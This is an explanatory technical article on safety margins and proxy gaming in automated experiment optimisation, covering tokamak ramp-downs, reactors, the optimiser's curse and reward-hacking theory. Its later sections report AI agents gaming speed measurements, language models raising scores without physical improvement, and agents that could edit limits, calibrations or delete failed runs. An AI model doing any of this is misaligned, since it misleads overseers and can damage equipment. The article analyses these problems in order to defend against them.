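If nobody has entered a limit, neither a log barrier nor a margin reward includes a term for it. A risk-sensitive objective might account for the limit through bad outcomes, but only after at least one run has crossed it. Until then, any protection is accidental. For example, keeping the reactor cool also lowers the solvent's vapour pressure, so a temperature margin may prevent a pressure failure.

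A margin term can also push an experiment past a limit that the model omits. In the earlier two-limit example, the margins were h₁ = y and h₂ = 0.12 − y/2, and y had no effect on performance. If the model leaves out the second limit, a log barrier on the first keeps increasing y, because a larger h₁ always improves the score. The experiment reaches the missing limit at y = 0.24 and violates it beyond that. Without a margin term, increasing y would not have improved the score. Capping the reward at h₁ = 0.06 would at least remove the incentive to increase y beyond 0.06. The DIII-D controller that could not cut its beam power any further met a missing limit of this kind.

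### A ramp-down experiment on the TCV tokamak

Leaving a disturbance out of the model can be as damaging as leaving out a limit. Wang, Pau and colleagues met this problem while designing the ramp-down, the last phase of a discharge, in which operators lower the plasma's current and energy (*Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, 2025). This often pushes the plasma towards several instability limits at once. Reducing the current too quickly, for example, can bring the plasma to the density limit, because the density falls more slowly than the current.

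The team trained a model that combines physical equations with neural networks. The training data came from 311 past discharges, only five of which were close to the high-performance conditions of interest. The model can simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs per second on one graphics processor, so a reinforcement-learning algorithm could test each plan under many simulated disturbances. The algorithm chose the plasma current, shape and beam heating over time. Operators then programmed the finished plan into the machine.

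The reward subtracted a constant for every time step, plus amounts proportional to the remaining current and energy, so faster ramp-downs scored better. It also penalised exceeding soft and hard limits, with weights of 1,000 and 50,000 in the last four discharges. The soft limit for density was 80% of the empirical density limit, and the hard limit was 100%. Other limits covered plasma pressure, the twist of the magnetic field and the growth rate of vertical movements.

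A penalty applied only if more than 5% of the simulated plasmas exceeded the limit. The plan could therefore avoid the soft penalty by keeping the 95th percentile of the density fraction below 0.8, and going lower brought no direct benefit. This works like tightening the constraint by a margin that depends on the simulated scatter. If the simulations leave out a source of scatter, the margin is too small.

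The algorithm planned discharge 81751 without allowing for errors in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall. In the experiment, a small deviation from the planned gap made the plasma's vertical movements grow about ten times faster. The plasma moved vertically out of control and disrupted.

The team then added random gap errors to the simulations. The revised plans reduced the plasma's radius less during the ramp-down, which probably kept the plasma closer to the outer wall, where the wall stabilises it more. Discharge 82875 had similar gap errors, but its vertical growth rate hardly changed.

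With almost no gap error, the failed discharge was the more stable of the two, but it lost margin much faster when the plasma moved. An optimiser that maximised the predicted margin at the planned settings would have favoured the failed plan.

The simulated disturbances also included errors in heat and particle confinement, radiated power, wall effects and the starting state of the plasma. The team derived some of the distributions from past data and chose others by judgement after finding new sources of error in experiments. But in discharge 82877, part of the beam heating failed and the plasma began the ramp-down with a tearing instability, neither of which the simulations covered. The plasma did not disrupt, which Wang and colleagues describe as fortunate.

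All four discharges on the final day ended below the target current, including two with a starting current 20% higher than any high-performance ramp-down in the training data. But the experiment had only nine ramp-downs, and the team used two of them to fix an old software fault. The evidence that modelling gap errors helps comes mainly from one discharge before the change and one after it, with further retraining in between. Wang and colleagues urge caution because wall conditions and other uncontrolled factors also change between discharges.

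### Guarding against a set of noise distributions

Instead of trusting one noise distribution, an experimenter can list several that might be true and maximise the expected outcome under the worst of them:

maximise over x the minimum over P in 𝒫 of E_P[Y(x)].

Here Y(x) is the outcome at setting x, and 𝒫 is the chosen set of distributions. This is the ordinary expected value if 𝒫 contains a single distribution, and the worst case if it contains every possible one. Inatsu lists this distributionally robust expectation alongside CVaR and value-at-risk, and proves a bound on the total expected shortfall of the randomised algorithm described earlier for all of them. The proof assumes that the outcome function comes from the Gaussian process in use, so a robust treatment of the noise does not protect against a wrong kernel.

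The table shows the results of applying several sets to the test problem with a crossing cost of 10. A noise mean of 0.05 has the same effect as moving the limit to 0.95.

| Noise distributions in the set | Margin | Crossing probability if the noise is 0.04 | Crossing probability if the limit is at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.02 | 0.065 | 5.2% | 23% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation up to 0.025 | 0.080 | 2.3% | 7% |
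| Gaussian, standard deviation up to 0.04 | 0.121 | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.02, mean up to 0.05 | 0.115 | 0.20% | 0.06% |
| Any shape, mean 0, standard deviation 0.02 | 0.199 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

A wider set gives a larger margin, which also protects against errors outside the set. The last row uses Cantelli's inequality, so it needs no assumption about the shape of the noise, but it reduces performance by about three times as much as the first row does.

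CVaR is a distributionally robust expectation. Its set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/q times as likely as the model does. With q = 5%, a crossing can be up to 20 times as likely as predicted, which is why CVaR multiplied the crossing cost by 20 in the test problem. But at the CVaR margin of 0.081, doubling the noise makes a crossing about 900 times as likely, and moving the limit to 0.95 makes it more than 2,000 times as likely, so both errors are far outside the set. Every distribution in the set also gives zero probability to any outcome that has zero probability in the model, so CVaR cannot allow for a failure that the model rules out.

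A distributionally robust objective therefore assumes that the correct distribution is somewhere in the set, rather than that one particular distribution is correct. Thirty safe runs could justify the second row of the table, because they determine the standard deviation to within about 13%, and 0.025 is roughly two standard errors above 0.02. They could not rule out a valve that sticks in one run out of a thousand, because there is a 97% chance that it would not stick in any of the 30. The experimenter has to know about the valve and include that failure in the set.

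## Whether an optimiser can game the margin term

An optimiser games a margin term when it raises the margin proxy without raising the true margin. If an experiment has several limits, the true margin is the smallest of the real margins, including those for limits the model omits. Gaming can happen even when the model of a limit is right on average, because the optimiser picks settings where the predicted margin is largest, and those are partly settings where the model overestimates it. An algorithm that only compares numbers can do this without any intent. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes the gap between a proxy and the true goal as a property of the proxy, "not the optimizer's intent".

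### Selecting favourable errors

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let A be the setting that looks best and B the one that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true margin is no higher than B's, so A's error (estimate minus true margin) is at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so A's error averages zero or more.

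The effect grows with the number of settings the optimiser compares. If the settings all have the same true margin and their estimates have independent normal errors, the highest of three estimates exceeds the true margin by 0.85 standard deviations on average, the highest of ten by 1.54 and the highest of a hundred by 2.5. Suppose the test problem gains a second setting that affects neither performance nor margin, and the optimiser compares 100 values of it at x = 0.95, where the true margin is 0.05. If the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest estimate is about 0.10. A margin of that size would imply about three crossings in ten million runs, but the real rate is 0.6% per run, which gives a 54% chance of completing 100 runs without a crossing.

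Correlated errors weaken the winner's curse. A Gaussian process makes similar errors at neighbouring settings, so 100 closely spaced settings may behave like a handful of independent ones. Real differences in margin also help, because the optimiser then selects for true margin as well as for error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that separates true margin from error. If the true margins vary around 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best-looking of 100 settings appears to have a margin of 0.121 but really has one of 0.085.

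The same selection effect occurs with a tightened constraint. Suppose the optimiser searches a grid with steps of 0.001 and picks the highest x whose estimated margin is at least 0.06. With the same independent errors, the setting it picks typically has a true margin of about 0.03, where about 6% of runs cross the limit. Each setting close to the limit has only a small chance of a large favourable error, but there are many such settings, and the optimiser favours them because they perform best.

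### How much an error is worth to each margin term

The table shows how much the margin term's contribution to the objective rises when the optimiser overestimates the margin by 0.05. The log barrier has η = 0.06, and the capped reward has a weight of 3 and a target of 0.06.

| Error | Linear reward, weight 1 | Log barrier | Capped reward | Expected value, crossing cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
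| True margin 0.06 appears to be 0.11 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0 | 0.013 |
| True margin 0.01 appears to be 0.06 | 0.050 | 0.108 | 0.150 | 3.07 |

In the first row, the setting is fairly safe but looks safer than it is. A linear reward raises the score most for such errors, and a capped reward doesn't raise it at all. The second row is the dangerous case, and there the ranking of the rewards reverses. A term that heavily penalises small margins also strongly favours any error that hides one. Changing the shape of the reward can't solve this, because the term depends only on the proxy.

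### Margins that hold at random settings and fail at chosen ones

In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a simulated membrane reactor, a chemical plant and a water network. They learned each constraint from data and added a safety margin meant to be large enough at 90% of random settings. An optimiser then chose settings for many different objectives.

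In a detailed test on the reactor and the plant, the margin was large enough at 90% or more of random settings in nearly all of the 30 runs. At the settings the optimiser chose, that share fell below 90% in 26 runs, and to 17% in the worst. Random settings equally close to the predicted boundary did much better in almost every run, so closeness to the boundary doesn't explain the drop. The margin barely helped in any of the three systems. Adding it left the share of the optimiser's choices that violated the true constraint at 49% in one system, and reduced it from 37% to 35% and from 51% to 49% in the other two.

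A small example adapted from their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose u and v both lie between 0 and 1 and the true limit is u + v ≤ 1, but the model leaves out u and predicts only v ≤ 1. Tightening the constraint to v ≤ 0.1 guarantees that the true limit holds whenever u is at most 0.9, which covers 90% of random settings. But an optimiser that gains from raising both variables picks u = 1 and v = 0.1, which breaks the limit every time.

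### Moving the hot spot away from the sensor

The remaining routes involve more than chance errors in the estimates. Suppose the reactor is a long tube with one thermocouple at 30 cm. The temperature along the tube follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm, peaking at 195 °C and falling towards 150 °C on either side. With the peak at 30 cm, the thermocouple shows the true margin of 5 K. A higher flow rate might move the peak to 40 cm. The thermocouple then reads 177 °C and the margin appears to be 23 K, although the peak is still 195 °C.

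Log barriers and margin rewards are the easiest to game, because they reward the measured margin directly. More data won't correct the error, since the thermocouple's low reading is accurate for its location and will recur in every run. CVaR of the yield is harder to game, because a runaway ruins the yield wherever it starts. But it offers that protection only after a runaway has happened. The experimenter could add a temperature penalty that acts earlier, but it would depend on the same thermocouple.

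### Shifting the danger to an unlisted limit

A chemist who adds one reactant gradually can increase the temperature margin by running the reaction cold. If the reaction is then too slow to consume the feed, unreacted material builds up and can later release its heat all at once. The temperature margin looks large while the heat still stored in the vessel, which matters more, increases.

*Experimental Safe Extremum Seeking for Accelerators* (2023) describes a similar conflict on a real machine. The experiment's safety measure was the current hitting a collimator, a device the beam must pass through. Squeezing the particle beam reduces that current, but if the beam is too narrow at the collimator, its particles repel each other strongly and it spreads out, causing losses further along. The performance objective was the current measured downstream, so squeezing too hard would have lowered the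 score. A reward based only on margin at the collimator would not have penalised those losses.

Linear rewards and log barriers are the easiest to game, because they keep rewarding extra margin at the listed limit however much there already is. This is also why the omitted limit failed in the earlier two-limit example.

### Finding regions where a predictor is wrongly confident

Some margins have no sensor. The DIII-D controller, for example, relied on a neural network's prediction of tearing, and its reward contained no penalty for plasmas unlike those in the training data. This kind of reward is the most vulnerable to errors in a learned predictor. A barrier on the lower confidence bound is less vulnerable because it avoids settings where the model's estimated uncertainty is high, but it gives no protection where that estimate is low and the prediction is wrong. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark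 for aircraft wing design, notes that its predictor's errors vary most far from the training data, which is also where optimisation pushes the design.

*Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) describes a crystal search that exploited its reward twice. The program proposed crystals, and its reward rose with how stable a learned energy model predicted them to be relative to known competing materials. The search moved into a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compositions that the model wrongly rated as extremely stable. Capping the reward removed that incentive, but the search then drifted to compositions with few known competitors in the reference data, where almost anything looks stable. The researchers then withheld the reward wherever the reference data were sparse.

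How much harm gaming the margin term can do depends on how large the rare prediction errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which optimising a proxy stays useful if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors, and becomes useless or harmful if extreme errors are more common. True margins are bounded, because a reactor can only get so cool, but a neural network's errors on unfamiliar inputs may not be. A very high predicted margin is therefore more suspect than a moderate one.

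### Choosing settings whose noise the record understates

CVaR and mean-variance objectives reward low scatter, so they favour settings where a few repeats happen to agree. Suppose 100 settings all have the test problem's noise of 0.02 and the optimiser has run each five times. The lowest estimated standard deviation will typically be about 0.005. At that setting, a mean margin of 0.010 appears large enough to keep the average margin over the worst 5% of runs at or above zero. The margin actually needed is 0.041, and with only 0.010, 31% of runs would cross the limit. With 30 repeats each, the lowest estimate is still only about 0.014.

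A slow sensor can have the same effect without any luck. If a thermocouple takes 10 seconds to register 63% of a sudden change, a 5-second spike of 15 K appears as 6 K. The optimiser will then tend to select recipes with short fluctuations over recipes with slow ones of the same size. A log barrier on the intended setting cannot be gamed this way because it does not depend on noise.

### When theory rules out gaming

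In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of available policies in the opposite order to the true reward. A tie under either reward doesn't count as opposite. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a fixed recipe. They prove that if the available policies include every way of randomising between actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally. For a finite list of policies that don't all behave identically, there is always an unhackable proxy that doesn't rate them all equally and doesn't rank them exactly as the true reward does.

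Randomising makes a difference because it turns a comparison of rankings into a comparison of averages. Suppose three recipes have true margins of 10, 6 and 2 K, and the proxy caps each at 6 K, giving 6, 6 and 2 K. The proxy puts no two recipes in the wrong order. Now suppose the experimenter uses the first recipe in 75% of runs and the third in the rest. This mixture has a mean true margin of 8 K, which is higher than the second recipe's 6 K, but its mean proxy is only 5 K, so the proxy ranks it below the second recipe.

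Experiment optimisers normally recommend a single setting, so the impossibility result applies less strongly to them than to reinforcement learning. For fixed recipes, any proxy that never falls as the true margin rises is unhackable. Such proxies include the capped margin, its logarithm and a margin measured from a misplaced limit. This guarantee covers little, because using a limit set 5 K too high preserves every ranking but can still lead the optimiser to recommend a setting that wrecks the reactor.

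Correct ranking also isn't enough when the optimiser trades margin against performance. If two recipes have true margins of 10 and 11 K but proxy margins of 10 and 20 K, the proxy ranks them correctly, but an optimiser that weights margin at 0.3 points of yield per kelvin would still give up as much as 3 points of yield for one extra kelvin of true margin. The theory scores each policy by its expected total reward, so it doesn't cover CVaR.

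Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that a hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and co-workers, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if optimising it yields less true reward than a reference policy does. A laboratory could apply this test by using its current recipe as the reference.

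### A rule for stopping early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why the true reward often rises at first and then falls as an optimiser pursues a proxy. Each policy is represented by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a fixed direction through it. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, moving in the proxy's direction improves both until the search reaches a face. The search must then continue along that face, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

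The stopping rule requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. It stops the search once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. If θ is 30°, the search can move along a face only if its path is within 60° of the proxy's direction. The path is then at most 90° from the true reward's direction, so the true reward cannot fall.

In 30,400 simulated tests, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

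A margin term fits these assumptions poorly. Margin usually varies nonlinearly with the settings, so the angle between the proxy and the true margin differs from place to place. In the tube reactor, extra cooling raises both the measured and the true margin, whereas moving the peak away from the thermocouple raises only the measured margin. The bound on θ also cannot come from the proxy's own readings, and Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it with an expensive but trustworthy measurement, which in an experiment could be an independent sensor. If the estimated bound is too small, the guarantee fails. The geometry suggests that a good time to take this measurement is when the search reaches an equipment limit and has to change direction.

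### Physical and simulated cases

There is little evidence of gaming in physical experiments. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2002 hardware experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolved circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation, though it was not gaming a margin term. *Applying machine learning optimization methods to the production of a quantum gas* (2019) describes an optimiser that minimised the temperature of a cloud of atoms. It could have done this by losing nearly all of the atoms, so the researchers built a threshold of 5,000 atoms into the cost function to prevent this.

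The DIII-D experiment is not a clear case of gaming either. The most cautious controller failed because it could not cut the beam power any further, not because the proxy looked good.

The shortage may exist partly because many automated laboratories directly measure the quantity they optimise. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gives the example of a film that a model predicts will be conductive. If measurement shows that it isn't, the loop discards it. Measurement corrects a bad prediction, but not a badly placed sensor or a missing limit, and it doesn't help if the test destroys the equipment.

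Evidence from simulations is much stronger. In *OPERA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had language models choose the steps of simulated optical experiments, then compared the visible score with a physical reference hidden from the models. When the models received only the score, it rose without any physical improvement in 23.6% of decisions, or 39.0% when they were told to prioritise it. In beam shaping, the score could rise as light moved outside the target area, much as a reactor's margin can appear to rise when the hot spot leaves the sensor. When the models also received separate readings of the physical conditions, the rates fell to 0.9% and 1.9%. Xu and colleagues later ran selected protocols on real instruments, but they measured how well the protocols worked, not how often the score rose without physical improvement.

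Engineering simulations show the same pattern. In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), the power-electronics designs chosen for the lowest stress in a ceramic part had the most optimistic predictions, which were off by about a quarter. *HFORD* (2026) reports that circuit designs chosen with a learned model can fail a full simulation even when the model is accurate on held-out data. In *Classifier-pruned Bayesian optimization for particle accelerator tuning* (2024), a learned model predicted beam losses of 0.16 to 0.17 at the chosen settings, where the full simulator gave 0.21 to 0.22. Some of this gap could come from a general bias in the model, because the comparison did not include randomly chosen settings.

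### Agents that can change more than the settings

An ordinary optimiser only chooses settings. An AI agent with access to the laboratory's software could also raise the limit from 200 to 205 °C, shift the thermocouple's calibration by 5 K or delete an aborted run. As in the earlier yield example, deleting the run would raise the CVaR without changing the reactor. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) calls such hacks general because editing the grader or deleting bad results would work on almost any task, whereas moving a hot spot exploits one measurement.

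*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that self-driving laboratories increasingly use AI agents to operate laboratory software, where a wrong command can damage equipment. This makes any gaming of the margin term a greater concern. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found that AI research agents gamed the speed measurement in 32% to 55% of test cases when asked to make code run faster.

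### Remedies

The table applies to an optimiser that can only choose settings.

| Remedy | Favourable errors | Moved hot spot | Unlisted limit | Overconfident predictor | Understated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bound on margin | Reduced | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Capped reward | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Open |
| Second sensor outside the objective | Detected | Detected if well placed | Detected if it measures the right quantity | Detected | Detected if fast enough |
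| Fresh measurements of the chosen setting | Closed | Open | Open | Closed if a sensor can measure the margin | Closed with enough repeats and a fast sensor |
| Interlock | Damage limited | Damage limited if its sensor is well placed | Damage limited if it covers that limit | Damage limited | Damage limited if fast enough |

A lower confidence bound helps most when some estimates are much less certain than others. If all are equally uncertain, it subtracts the same amount from each, so the ranking doesn't change. In the example with 100 settings and β = 2, the top-ranked setting's lower bound averages 0.06 and is above the true margin of 0.05 in 90% of cases. For all 100 bounds to hold at once with 95% probability, β has to be about 3.3. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a correction that adapts to the amount of selection and allows for any correlation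 between the errors.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme values towards the average. In the example with varying true margins, this reduces the apparent 0.121 to the correct 0.085. A Gaussian process's mean includes such a correction, provided the kernel and noise level are right. Ben-Haim asks where the required probabilities would come from, and Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to the prior after selection. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against a set of plausible proxies instead of relying on one. An experimenter could similarly fit several models of the limit and use the lowest predicted margin, which helps as long as at least one model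 predicts a low enough margin at the chosen setting.

Capping the reward is simple and removes the incentive to pursue implausibly large margins. But as the crystal search showed, the optimiser can still find an easier way to reach the cap. A cap also doesn't prevent the dangerous case in which a small margin looks just large enough.

A second sensor works best if its readings never enter the objective. In the tube reactor, a thermocouple at 40 cm would read 195 °C when the peak moved there, and the disagreement with the first sensor would reveal the problem. If the peak sat halfway between the two sensors, both would read about 190 °C, still 5 K below the peak. If the objective used both readings, the optimiser could raise its score by moving the peak beyond 40 cm. Xu and colleagues' results suggest a compromise for experiments that need more feedback. In a separate comparison, combining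 all the physical checks into one number reduced misleading score increases from 39.5% to 11.6%, and reporting each check separately reduced such increases to 2.3%.

Fresh measurements of the chosen setting remove the selection bias, because their errors did not influence the choice. In the 100-setting example, the new measurements would average 0.05. The bias returns if the experimenter keeps rejecting candidates until one passes. Suppose the experimenter measures each candidate once more, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and passes it if the measured margin is at least 0.08. A setting with a true margin of 0.05 passes 6.7% of the time, so the chance that at least one of ten such candidates passes is about 50%.

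Thind and colleagues turn re-measurement into a formal test. They fix the safety margin, let the optimiser choose settings for 300 new objectives and count how many settings violate the true constraint. If at most 19 do, they certify that the risk of a violation is no more than 12%. They checked 22 certified margins on further objectives and found violation rates of at most 5%, while the eight rejected margins they checked had rates between 13% and 20%. Choosing and certifying one margin took 1,800 simulator calls. Where crossing the limit does irreversible damage, the risk must be far lower. Certifying even 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 checks without a violation, so the method needs a simulator that represents the limit correctly. Checks can also improve the model. In the power-electronics study, two rounds of adding the re-checked designs to the training data removed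 most of the error at the best compromise designs.

An interlock can stop a run before a gamed margin causes damage, though it doesn't prevent the gaming itself. *Introduction to Beam Instrumentation and Diagnostics* (2016) describes accelerators in which beam-loss monitors trigger an abort when losses exceed a set rate. The interlock needs its own sensor, because one that shares the optimiser's thermocouple will miss any hot spot that the thermocouple misses. The objective should also penalise each trip, or the optimiser may rely on the interlock to run close to the limit. If an AI agent runs the experiment, the trip threshold, the calibration and the raw data must be stored on a system that the agent cannot write to.
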